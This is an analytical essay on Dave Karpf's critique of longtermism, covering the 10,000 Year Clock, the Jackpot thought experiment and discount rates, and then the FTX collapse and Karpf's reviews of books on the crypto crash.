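# Dave Karpf on effective altruism and longtermism, before and after the fall of FTX

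## Karpf, effective altruism and longtermism up to the summer of 2022

David Karpf, who writes as Dave, is an associate professor in the School of Media and Public Affairs at George Washington University. He studies digital politics and the history of predictions about the digital future. He is a critic of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our main moral concerns today. He argues that longtermism flatters technology billionaires and gives them an excuse to neglect people alive today. Karpf made this case at length in a newsletter essay in August 2022, three months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ruined longtermism's most famous donor.

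Karpf came to technology through environmental politics. He spent about 15 years in various roles at the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organisation, and sat on its board from 2004 to 2010, according to his George Washington University faculty page, *David Karpf*. His first two books are about how the internet changed such organisations. *The MoveOn Effect* (2012) compares a new generation of online advocacy groups with older ones like the Sierra Club, and *Analytic Activism* (2016) covers how those groups use data to choose tactics and engage their members.

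Karpf's second book came out a month after Donald Trump's election, in a very different world from the one he had written it for. So in 2018, as he told Hendrix (2022) in *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley*, he read 25 years of the technology magazine WIRED, cover to cover, in about six weeks. He found that the internet changed very quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s, but that after about 2010 the magazine kept announcing radical changes that mostly didn't happen. He also saw a political use for the talk of speed, since people who say that technology moves too fast for outsiders to understand are also saying that nobody should regulate it. By June 2022 he thought technologists were excited about the future again largely because they had "gotten real tired of being blamed for the present".

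Karpf writes about the internet, politics and this history in his newsletter, *The Future, Now and Then*. In *Some personal news*, a post announcing a contract with the publisher Norton, he explained that he had started the newsletter to work out ideas for a book. That book is *Vaporware, Inc.*, subtitled *How Silicon Valley Sells the Future to Control the Present*, and NetGalley lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. He therefore approaches longtermism as an old environmentalist who has read many failed forecasts. He is not a moral philosopher and does not claim to be one.

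### Effective altruism and its turn to the long term

Longtermism developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and acts on the results. The movement began in the late 2000s and was first centred in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill were among its founders. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* traces the movement's ideas to the utilitarianism of the philosopher Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom's work at Oxford on threats to humanity, early research in California on the long-term effects of AI, and a fashion among newly rich technologists for measuring what their donations achieve.

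The standard example of the method is mosquito nets. Nets are cheap and malaria kills many people, so a donor can estimate the cost of saving a life with nets and compare it with the cost of other ways to save one. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, calculated that the over $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medication in 2021 saved more than 36,000 lives. Effective altruists apply the same test to careers. Some practise earning to give, which means taking a highly paid career to donate much of the income.

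Effective altruism's method can also be applied to people who do not yet exist. Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism* explains that once some effective altruists counted unborn generations, they could "scan eternity" for people to help efficiently, instead of scanning only the Earth. They turned their attention to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. By 2022, Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, had directed $260 million to the potential risks of advanced AI. Money also continued to go to fighting malaria, so the movement as a whole had not turned away from helping people alive today. Karpf's August essay is only about longtermism and never mentions effective altruism by name, so its argument does not extend to charities that provide mosquito nets.

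### The longtermist argument

In *What We Owe the Future*, the book that prompted Karpf to write about longtermism, MacAskill bases his case for it on three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can affect how their lives go.

MacAskill supports the first premise by comparing distance in time with distance in space. If someone could stop a plague from killing thousands of people in a town, the date of the outbreak would not in itself matter. He accepts that people may give extra weight to their families and contemporaries, and claims only that future people matter significantly. The second premise is arithmetic. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammalian species does, and the population stays at its present size, then eighty trillion people are yet to come, ten thousand for every person now alive. MacAskill admits that the third premise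 is the hardest to establish. His plainest evidence is that carbon dioxide will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to preindustrial levels by natural processes, so people who drive and fly are already shaping the far future.

Strong longtermism goes much further, holding that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider decisions such as how a society should spend its money or which career a person should choose. They argue that every option that is close to the best overall in these situations is also close to the best for the far future, and that it delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as everything from about a century after the decision onwards.

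Their argument compares the good that money can do now with the expected number of future lives. They take nets as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do now, at about $4,000 per life saved, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They calculate the expected number of future lives by multiplying the number in each possible future by the probability of that future and adding the results. In the most modest scenario they tabulate, humanity stays on Earth for 10⁴ centuries with 10¹⁰ lives in each, or 10¹⁴ lives in all. If that figure is right and extinction would prevent all of those lives, $100 spent on preventing extinction would do as much good as $100 spent on nets by lowering the probability of extinction by 0.025 ÷ 10¹⁴, which is one chance in four quadrillion.

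Larger scenarios lower the threshold further. Greaves and MacAskill put the number of lives at 10³⁶ if biological humans settle the Milky Way, so even a 0.01% chance of that future adds 10³² to the expected total. A 50% chance that there will be no future people at all would only halve that number. A reader may well suspect that something has gone wrong if a one-in-ten-thousand chance of settling the galaxy determines what to do about malaria. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their assumption about how to treat very small probabilities is controversial and may be essential to the argument. They also insist that their claim is comparative, and they do not think that the benefits of malaria nets are small, only that other benefits are many times larger.

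A person can accept longtermism without accepting the strong version, which ranks the far future above everything else. For example, a government that spends more on preventing pandemics partly for the sake of people not yet born is acting on the weaker version. Karpf does not separate the two. He summarises longtermists as holding that trillions of future people have interests that "far outweigh our own", which is close to the strong view, while the book he was responding to defends the weaker one. The confusion is understandable, given that MacAskill has argued for both.

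### August 2022

*What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 and received far more publicity than moral philosophy usually does. Karpf listed some of it at the start of his essay: an adapted excerpt in the New York Times, a Time magazine cover story, an article in Foreign Affairs, an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein and a long profile in the New Yorker. Even a sceptical review, Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022), called the book's central argument "difficult to dispute".

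Karpf saw little to object to in longtermism as a classroom thought experiment, and did not much want to dispute it as an argument. He worried that it had taken on the trappings of a social movement, one popular with rich technologists like Elon Musk, and he thought people should ask who was promoting it and why. The publicity reminded him of something he had already written about.

### The clock in the mountain

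In 2020, just before the pandemic, Karpf published an essay in WIRED about the 10,000 Year Clock. Danny Hillis, a pioneer of parallel computing, thought of the clock in the 1980s. In 1995 he described it as a machine that would tick once a year, with a century hand and a cuckoo that would come out every millennium. He and Stewart Brand, the editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, started the Long Now Foundation to build it.

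The design has changed since, but it is still as ambitious. In *Clock in the Mountain*, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of WIRED and a member of the foundation's board, describes a mechanism hundreds of feet tall inside a limestone mountain in West Texas. It has a titanium pendulum, ten chimes that never repeat a melody in ten thousand years, and a winding station that takes two or three visitors to turn. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the land. By early 2023 he had put $42 million into the project, according to Marketplace's *A clock for the next civilization* (2023).

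Karpf made this attack in WIRED, which had once been the clock's greatest advocate, as the anthropologist Vincent Ialenti recalls in *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*, an essay on the foundation. Karpf called the clock a monument to "a profound failure of the imagination". He thought its backers could picture visitors arriving thousands of years from now, yet ignored the climate catastrophe already under way and how unevenly its harms would fall. He also mocked how hard the clock is to visit. It stands inside a mountain owned by the billionaire Jeff Bezos, near his private spaceport, and Karpf suggested that the quickest way in was to ask Bezos for an invitation at Davos. He wrote that everyone else had more pressing concerns in the here and now.

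One passage, about cancer, still angered Karpf in 2022. Besides working on the clock, Hillis had co-founded Applied Proteomics, a biotechnology company he hoped would speed up cancer research. In 2011 a WIRED interviewer asked how he could justify working on the clock instead. Hillis answered that nothing he could work on, including cancer, mattered more, because he thought that in the long run the clock would "make more difference to more people". Karpf, who has lost friends and relatives to cancer, replied that he would like the cure sooner rather than later. He concluded more generally that on a long enough view the date of a cure hardly matters, because everyone it saved will be dead in 500 years anyway.

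This story is weak evidence that the clock led to lost lives. Karpf himself reports that Applied Proteomics sold its assets in 2018 without a commercially viable product, and no one can know whether more of Hillis's time would have changed that. The general lesson also misdescribes strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill count a life saved this year in full, even after the person eventually dies, so on their view the value of getting a cure ten years earlier includes every life it saves in those ten years.

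Even after this correction, longtermist reasoning could still produce the ranking Karpf objects to, with the clock ahead of a cancer company, if the clock improved the prospects of the next ten thousand years even slightly. The ranking depends on that improvement, and Hillis doesn't explain in his remark how a clock would help anybody, so Karpf is right to be suspicious of such a large claim.

Kelly writes that part of the reason for building the clock is "just so people will ask this question". The Long Now Foundation warns that civilisation's attention span is growing dangerously short, perhaps because of accelerating technology, markets and elections. It hopes the clock will do for thinking about time what photographs of Earth from space did for thinking about the environment. In The Appendix's *Interview with Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation*, Rose pointed to problems that people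 can take on if they have a hundred years or a thousand, but not if they have two years or a quarter. Climate change is an obvious example. On this reasoning Karpf has the matter backwards, since short horizons are a large part of why governments and companies have done so little about emissions.

That is a decent reply, but it rests on a hope about what visitors will feel, and the foundation offers no evidence that contemplating the clock changes anyone's behaviour. Some supporters gave Ialenti a weaker reply at a campfire in Nevada. They said the clock is a piece of theatre, and that it still does its job when it provokes critics into thinking about inheritance and privilege. If so, criticism can't count as evidence that the clock has failed.

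Ialenti's own defence is more modest. He notes that the film *The Smurfs 2* had a budget of $105 million, and that cathedrals and pyramids inspire people even though they had privileged patrons. The price comparison shows that the clock is not a scandalous waste of money, but it does little to rebut Karpf's main charge, which concerns attention. Ialenti also concedes that few people would choose a billionaire's clock as the most realistic remedy for short-term habits that the technology industry profits from.

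Later events have mostly supported Karpf on whose clock it is. In the summer of 2026 the foundation announced that Bezos had taken over the Texas clock. His team will finish it with his own anniversary displays, and he has promised the foundation's members priority when he opens the site to the public. The foundation is looking for a less remote site for the next clock, which might eventually answer the complaint about access.

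### Long Now and longtermism compared

The foundation, Karpf wrote in August 2022, "isn't quite the same as longtermism, but it isn't all that different either". He placed the foundation in the West Coast technology scene of the late 1990s and longtermism in the moral philosophy departments of Oxford and Cambridge. The clock's builders invite people to think in centuries and millennia. Longtermists add a utilitarian calculation and arrive at a list of priorities, with preventing existential risks at the top. On his account, both groups believe that technological change is accelerating and mostly good, and that the present is the fulcrum of human history. He found the second belief grating. He suspected that we live at *a* fulcrum point, and that our actions don't matter much more than those of our ancestors or descendants.

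Karpf has good grounds for the charge about the fulcrum. Hillis wrote in 1995 that he sensed he was alive "at a time of important change", and MacAskill argues that few people who ever live will have as much power to improve the future as people do now. The charge of techno-optimism fits the longtermists less well. Greaves and MacAskill note that technological progress creates new extinction risks as well as protection against old ones, and longtermists who fear hostile AI do not welcome every invention.

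Karpf also passes over a difference in scale. The clock's ten thousand years match the age of civilisation, which the foundation says puts us in the middle of the journey, whereas Greaves and MacAskill put us on the first page of the novel. At ten billion lives a century, the clock's horizon takes in about a trillion people, a hundredth of the smallest total in their table. Numbers as large as theirs allow the future to far outweigh the present in a calculation. The clock's builders did not need such numbers, because they were not trying to tell anyone which charity to fund.

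Longtermists were trying to do that. Karpf's worst criticism of the clock was that it distracted rich people from present harm. A ranking of risks can also direct their money away from that harm. He thought the longtermist ranking gave rich people cover to ignore inequality, racism and sexism, as well as climate change, which ranks lower because many longtermists do not expect it to end humanity.

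## August 2022: Karpf's moral case against longtermism

Karpf tested that ranking on a catastrophe from science fiction. His essay, "Against Jackpot-Longtermism", takes its title from the Jackpot, a slow disaster in William Gibson's novels *The Peripheral* and *Agency* that kills 80% of the world's people. It has no single cause or clear beginning. Droughts, crop failures and weakening antibiotics pile up as the climate changes, and the world afterwards is rich, inventive and strangely empty.

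### The Jackpot

Karpf asked how a longtermist should weigh the Jackpot, an extreme combination of non-existential risks, including poor public health. Humanity survives it and keeps its technology. Given another century or two, the population grows back, as Europe's did after the Black Death, and nobody in the far future mourns. Karpf therefore concluded that such risks do not matter to a longtermist in the longest term. He called this exclusive priority for existential risk the central problem with longtermism, and the part that makes it "actively dangerous".

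Karpf gives no figures for his claim, but MacAskill's are enough to check it. A Jackpot today would kill 6.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people. Extinction would also prevent the 80 trillion later lives in MacAskill's modest estimate. The first number is 0.008% of the last, or 1 in 12,500, so someone who simply adds up expected lives should value equally preventing the Jackpot for certain and lowering the probability of extinction by 0.008 percentage points.

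That figure assumes a full recovery and leaves out the people who would go unborn along the way. If the population climbed back in a straight line over two centuries, about 8 billion births would be missing, making the figure roughly 1 in 5,500. Doubting the recovery itself changes the result much more. If there were a 1% chance that humanity never recovered from the Jackpot and lost its whole future, the expected loss would be 800 billion future lives, 125 times the number of deaths. A longtermist therefore has an enormous reason to prevent the Jackpot, but over 99% of that reason comes from people who do not exist yet rather than from the 6.4 billion who would die. Karpf's unease about this seems justified.

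In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The Jackpot is milder than the 99% war, so anyone who agrees with Parfit should think extinction is far worse than the Jackpot.

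Parfit seems to have been right about most people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted extinction prevented but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allows recovery. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that Americans ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment, they asked some participants to think first about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which participants said preventing it should become society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how they traded extinction off against other problems. Karpf's priorities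 are close to most people's. A majority can be wrong about a moral question, as Parfit pointed out in his discussion of discounting.

The 1 in 12,500 figure also depends on counting a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objected in Boston Review's *The New Moral Mathematics* that MacAskill's conclusions rest on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics, the study of the value of adding people to the world. Parfit argued that someone who sees little value in a mere sum of happiness may still care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and that the highest achievements in these may lie centuries ahead. That person can think extinction far worse than the Jackpot without counting missing births as equivalent to any number of deaths.

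Karpf went further and warned that longtermism could justify "outright ghoulish behavior". His example was a longtermist who condemns any government that stands in the way of Elon Musk's interstellar ambitions, on behalf of trillions of future people. This warning is less persuasive, because Greaves and MacAskill build their argument on far-future benefits that people can obtain "without net near-future harm". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, even suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. Greaves and MacAskill's argument still allows neglect, though, because they measure benefits against a baseline in which the money is wasted. By that measure, a foundation that pays for asteroid detection and ignores malaria does no near-future harm.

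Longtermists usually answer the charge of neglect by saying that the interests of present and future people overlap. In *The Case for Longtermism*, the New York Times essay that Karpf quotes, MacAskill denies that anyone must sacrifice the present. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people prematurely every year, so moving off those fuels helps people now as well as later. In *What We Owe the Future*, he also treats the collapse of civilisation, technological stagnation and the persistence of bad values as long-term dangers, so his longtermism is broader than the one Karpf describes.

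*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the exclusive focus on existential risk outright. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

gain = (P₁ − P₀)V₀ + P₁(V₁ − V₀)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and V is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 means we waste the resources, and 1 means we act. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse at all times. With V₀ set at 1, the gain is 0.01 − 0.05, or −0.04, so the government would do more harm than good even though it makes us safer. On this view, a longtermist should care a great deal about who holds power and which values prevail when institutions become hard to change.

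Piper reports in *What We Owe The Future*, a review with the same title as the book, that most longtermists generally put preventing extinction first instead. Even the wider view values relieving present suffering mostly for its effects on the far future. Piper, who shares most of MacAskill's outlook, finds it hard to count the abolition of slavery as a longtermist achievement on his terms, because its main justification is the good it did for people already enslaved and for their children and grandchildren. A health clinic would be even harder to count as one. The reply therefore does not answer Karpf's complaint about neglect, but that complaint is about how longtermists rank priorities and does not show that they are indifferent to suffering.

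### Discounting future lives

Karpf thought people could reject longtermism and still care about the future by adopting a discount rate, a yearly rate for giving future benefits and harms less weight than present ones. At 1% a year, a life 50 years from now counts for about 0.61 of a life today, and a life 750 years from now for about 1/1,740.

Even this modest rate greatly changes the Jackpot calculation. Suppose MacAskill's 80 trillion people arrive at a steady 100 million births a year. Discounted at 1%, they count as about 10 billion present lives. Extinction would then be equivalent to losing 18 billion lives, including the 8 billion people alive now. Preventing the Jackpot for certain would be worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by about 36 percentage points, compared with 0.008 points without the discount. The result therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can justify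 the discount.

Karpf did not propose a specific discount rate. He asked for one "that increases over time", and he may only have meant that the total discount should grow with distance in time, so that we owe more to people 50 years away than to people 750 years away. Any constant rate has that effect. But his words literally mean that the yearly rate itself should rise, say from 1% over the next century to 3% after that.

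A rising discount rate of this kind can make a society contradict itself. Suppose it must choose between saving 1,000 people in 150 years and 3,000 people in 200 years. The 3% rate applies to the 50 years between the two dates, so the society divides the 3,000 by 1.03⁵⁰, or about 4.4, gets roughly 680, and plans to save the 1,000. A century later, the two groups are only 50 and 100 years away, and the 1% rate covers both. People now divide the 3,000 by about 1.6, get roughly 1,800, and reverse the plan, although they have learned nothing new. Tying the rates to calendar dates would prevent the reversal, but people in 2150 would then have to discount their grandchildren's lives at 3% a year while we discount our grandchildren's at 1%, which is hard to defend.

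This may not trouble Karpf much, since different generations have different children and can reasonably disagree about whom to put first. But in that case the reason for the priority is family ties, not when people live.

Karpf makes his own argument for discounting by analogy with the past. The bubonic plague killed about half of Europe, and hardly anyone mourns its victims today, though people do mourn tragedies from 50 years ago. He thinks our responsibility to future people should fade in the same way the further away they are in time. But grief depends on memory and personal ties, and the fact that we have stopped grieving doesn't make the plague deaths less bad. We also cannot help the victims. If we could prevent the plague without disturbing later history, refusing because it happened long ago would be monstrous.

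Karpf also says that the moral worth of past people is "effectively zero". That would apply equally to someone who died last week and someone who died in the plague, so it doesn't support a gradual discount. He also concedes nearly all a longtermist needs, because he grants that people living fifty years from now will have full moral standing then, which is when any harm we leave behind would reach them.

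Parfit made the classic case against discounting welfare merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, so a government could treat leaks of nuclear waste far in the future as trivial. Like MacAskill after him, Parfit compared time with space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger is not excused by the distance, and nobody proposes that we care some percentage less about people for each yard between us. Effects further in the future are often harder to predict, and later people may be richer than we are. These are real reasons to give some effects less weight, but Parfit thought we should state each one separately, because none of them reliably grows at a fixed rate per year.

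Parfit discussed two other considerations that could give Karpf most of what he wants: we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and we may hold that no generation must make unlimited sacrifices for later ones. MacAskill also accepts some partiality. But Parfit limited it where grave harm is concerned, so a government that expects its nuclear tests to kill people may not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims are foreigners. A cap on sacrifice would have served Karpf better than a discount rate, because it would protect living people from the claims of trillions of future people without treating a death in 750 years as less important than one today.

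### The broken bottle

MacAskill argues against discounting future harm with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the shards on the trail, where a child later cuts herself. He asks whether it matters if this happens in a week, a decade or a century, and answers, "Harm is harm, whenever it occurs." Parfit had already made a similar point about broken glass in a wood and a child hurt by it a hundred years later. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out an odd implication of the opposite view, that the hiker would be excused on learning that the child was not yet born when the bottle broke.

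Karpf replied that after a century he would still feel some guilt, but would also wonder why nobody had picked up the glass. He would ask whether someone had defunded the Park Service, or whether there were no volunteers. He argued that as time passes, responsibility moves "from me to us", and the question changes from how to live a moral life to how to govern a complex society.

Karpf has identified other people who should have prevented the harm, and perhaps the hiker deserves less of the blame, but the child is hurt just as badly. He does have a point about likelihood. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody clears up the glass, the chance that it is still there after a century is only 0.6%. The hiker should then expect to do far less harm a century from now than next week. Parfit accepts this kind of discount for probability, but it would no longer apply if the Park Service ceased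 to exist.

Karpf's reply also requires successors who are able to clean up. According to PopMatters, MacAskill answers the idea that future people can take care of themselves by saying that it is easier to avoid burning coal than to take carbon dioxide out of the air. After an extinction, nobody would be left to clean up. Karpf's reply therefore works far better for litter than for the risks that longtermists put first. He is still right that one hiker is a poor model for most long-term dangers. MacAskill himself proposes constant monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, which is plainly a job for public institutions.

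### A turning point or the turning point

Karpf suspected that our time is only one turning point among many, and he expected us to become "background for the living", as our ancestors have. He did not argue for the suspicion in detail.

The longtermist case starts with economic growth. MacAskill notes that the world economy now doubles about every 19 years, whereas doubling took hundreds of years before the Industrial Revolution. Growth this fast cannot last long on a historical scale. In *What We Owe the Future*, he calculates that at 2% a year, output in ten thousand years would be 10⁸⁶ times what it is now, but there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within ten thousand light years. That is a good argument that we live in an unusual era, but the era could last for thousands of years. Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, a period that also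 includes many generations besides ours. Karpf could accept both claims and still say that we are at *a* turning point.

The case for the present century depends on new technology. MacAskill cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds the possibility of lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals had not drifted. According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

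Piper doubts that people can steer the distant future without something like lock-in. MacAskill's historical examples are mostly successes, and Piper asks how many other people tried to shape the future and failed. Most of the successes also lasted for centuries, while MacAskill's argument depends on effects that last for millennia. Extinction is an exception because its effects are permanent.

Karpf's suspicion has a consequence that he did not draw. If Ord is right that this century carries a one in six risk, and every later century carries the same risk, humanity can expect to survive only five more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would add one more, or about 10 billion lives at present population levels, not so far from the 6.4 billion deaths in the Jackpot. To get anywhere near 80 trillion lives, the risk has to fall steeply after the present danger and stay low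 for hundreds of thousands of years. The longtermist argument therefore depends on our time being more or less *the* turning point. It could be, if we learn to control the dangerous technologies and invent no worse ones. If it is only one of many, the expected number of future lives is far smaller, and ordinary catastrophes matter much more in comparison.

### What Karpf accepts

Karpf ended up agreeing with longtermists more than his title suggests. He wrote that we should build a better world for people alive today, try to pass a better one on to our children, and guard against existential risks. "Of course we should," he added. He objected to letting existential risks crowd out all the others, but he did not say how much we should do to guard against them. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans a version of that question, the median answer was 11% of global income, compared with the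 2% they believed the world was already spending.

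## The FTX collapse and Karpf's account of it, 2022 to 2023

In November 2022, three months after Karpf published his essay, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the largest donors to longtermist causes, went bankrupt. He was 30 and had made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Six months earlier, he had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their money.

### The rise and fall of FTX

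Bankman-Fried met MacAskill in 2012, as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Crary (2023) recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that MacAskill advised him to earn to give. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency hedge fund. Two years later he opened FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and traded digital coins. It grew into the second largest in the world.

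In 2022 he financed the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker with MacAskill among its advisers. The fund committed $29 million to two organisations MacAskill was involved with: $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Crary calls his main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. Roughly another $7 million went to fellowships, prizes and similar projects.

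Early that November, customers learned that Alameda's finances looked shaky and rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them, because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Alameda. The Future Fund's team, including MacAskill, resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In April 2026 Kaplan rejected his motion for a new trial, which Bankman-Fried had written himself and then tried to withdraw, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order. The judges found that he had reassured customers while transferring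 billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying records to hide it, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). He could still appeal to the Supreme Court. He has also asked Donald Trump for a pardon, which Trump has said he will not grant, according to Bitcoin Magazine.

### What Karpf wrote about it

Karpf had attacked longtermism in August 2022, but FTX, which collapsed that November, appears in none of the titles of his newsletter posts from that year. Three of his last seven posts of 2022 have titles about Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought.

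Karpf briefly mentions FTX in *One year later*, a post from that November about ConstitutionDAO. This group of cryptocurrency enthusiasts had raised about $49 million in under a week to bid for an original copy of the US constitution. They lost the auction but declared victory anyway. Karpf cites FTX once as a reason to expect Bitcoin to fall further, and once as a disaster that made ConstitutionDAO look "adorably well-intentioned and harmless" by comparison.

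The post matters more for its theory of how a bubble grows. Karpf noticed that the average gift of $206.26 that ConstitutionDAO advertised, from 17,437 donors, was the median. If it had been the mean, the group would have raised only $3.6 million. The true mean was about $2,810, so he inferred that a handful of rich backers had supplied most of the money, although the advertised figures suggested a grassroots campaign. He thought the backers were buying favourable news stories, which drew in new investors and raised the value of the coins they already held. He wanted a more adversarial technology press as a remedy. He could have asked whether Bankman-Fried's philanthropy worked in the same way, but he doesn't discuss it in the post.

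In his review of the year, Karpf was surprised to find "Against Jackpot-Longtermism" among his five most-read pieces. He had expected about six readers for such an obscure topic, but many people turned out to share his misgivings about "William MacAskill's late-summer publicity tour". He did not mention that MacAskill's best-known donor had since gone bankrupt.

Karpf published his long account of the collapse, *The chroniclers of the crypto collapse*, on 19 December 2023, a few weeks after the conviction. It reviews three books whose authors had started work during the boom and had to decide what to do when it ended.

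*Easy Money*, by the actor Ben McKenzie and the journalist Jacob Silverman, was meant to expose the fraud central to the crypto industry. By the time they finished, the bubble had burst and everyone could see the fraud, so they made the book McKenzie's first-person account of investigating it. Karpf calls the book good but prefers the pair's earlier articles, which appeared when few reporters were asking hard questions.

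Karpf gives the highest praise to *Number Go Up*, by the Bloomberg reporter Zeke Faux. Faux had planned from the start to chronicle a crash, and his travel budget covered a trip to Cambodia to track down a scam and human trafficking ring. Karpf calls it the definitive book on the subject and the one he will give students in ten years. The finance writer Patrick McKenzie also ranks it first in *A review of Number Go Up, on crypto shenanigans*.

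Karpf judges Michael Lewis, who wrote *The Big Short*, much more harshly. Lewis had chosen Bankman-Fried as the hero of *Going Infinite* in late 2021 and, in Karpf's view, never changed his mind. Karpf enjoyed the chapters on the rise of FTX but described those on its fall as "an irredeemable garbage fire". Lewis concluded that none of the money was missing, only hard to find, and kept defending this during the trial while Bankman-Fried's lieutenants described their crimes in court. Roberts (2023), who edited Fortune's cryptocurrency coverage, also concluded in *‘Going Infinite’ review* that Lewis "got played by his own protagonist".

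Karpf's portrait of Bankman-Fried mostly reinterprets scenes from Lewis's book. In one, Bankman-Fried plays a video game during a video call with Anna Wintour, the editor of Vogue, and more or less agrees to pay for the Met Gala. Lewis presents him as a restless genius who can win in two worlds at once. Karpf sees a rich man with poor impulse control, and points out that Bankman-Fried lost the game and later broke the promise. In another scene, Bankman-Fried refuses to hire a chief financial officer because he supposedly knows how much money the company has, though he doesn't. Karpf credits him with one real advantage, bringing Wall Street's quantitative trading to cryptocurrency before other Wall Street traders arrived. Otherwise, Karpf describes him as a terrible manager and "a gifted liar".

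Karpf's review of Lewis's book never mentions effective altruism, longtermism or MacAskill. The omission is striking because the review opens with William Gibson's novels and describes the Jackpot, the catastrophe Karpf had used to argue against longtermism sixteen months earlier. Lewis's book also gave him an opportunity to discuss effective altruism. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), Lewis writes that the movement fuelled Bankman-Fried's rise, and Defector's *Michael Lewis's 'Going Infinite' Goes In Circles* attacks Lewis for treating that altruism as an excuse. Karpf blames Lewis for trusting a liar and for staying neutral about cryptocurrency.

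### Did the philosophy encourage the fraud?

Other critics treated the philosophy as central to the collapse. Vice's *OK, WTF Is Longtermism* called questions about how to do the most good "core to the fall" of Bankman-Fried. The most precise version of this argument concerns his attitude to risk.

A person who spends money on himself gets less out of the second billion than the first, but a donor may not, because there are always more people to help. If so, the donor seems to have no reason to avoid risk and should take any gamble that raises the expected total. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried added some caveats but was willing to play repeatedly.

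Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so after ten rounds it has risen by about 22%. But the player loses everything unless he wins every round, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12%. The whole expected gain comes from roughly one case in 840, in which he ends up with 1,024 times what he started with.

A gambler betting money instead of a planet could stake 2% of it each time. Her expected gain over ten rounds would be only 0.4%, but ten straight losses would leave her with 82% of her money. In a review of the forecaster Nate Silver's book on gamblers, the retired actuary Jim Lynch complains that people like Bankman-Fried "harp on expected value, but they ignore the probability of ruin". He calls them risk takers, as opposed to risk managers.

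This explains how someone might lose a fortune but not why he would steal one, since a person can bet everything he owns honestly. Suppose he instead bets $1 billion of his customers' money at the same odds and, if he wins, returns the deposits and donates the winnings. In expectation, charity gains $510 million and the customers lose $490 million. The expected net gain is $20 million, so if a collapse did even $41 million of further damage, the bet would do more harm than good.

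In those figures, a dollar in a customer's account counts the same as a dollar given to charity. Effective altruists do not generally believe the two are equal, and their case for giving depends on the difference. If the donated dollar does ten times as much good, a collapse would have to do over $9 billion of further damage before the theft stopped looking worthwhile. Simple arithmetic can therefore favor stealing from cryptocurrency traders to buy malaria nets, and anyone who accepts the arithmetic needs some further reason not to steal.

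MacAskill says the movement has always supplied one. On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, he wrote that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned effective altruism's principles. He pointed to his book *What We Owe the Future*, which says that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even for the best outcome. The philosopher Richard Chappell defends utilitarianism on similar grounds. He argues that people are bad at judging when a lie or theft will pay off, especially when they stand to benefit, so someone who wants the best results should keep to reliable rules against lying and stealing.

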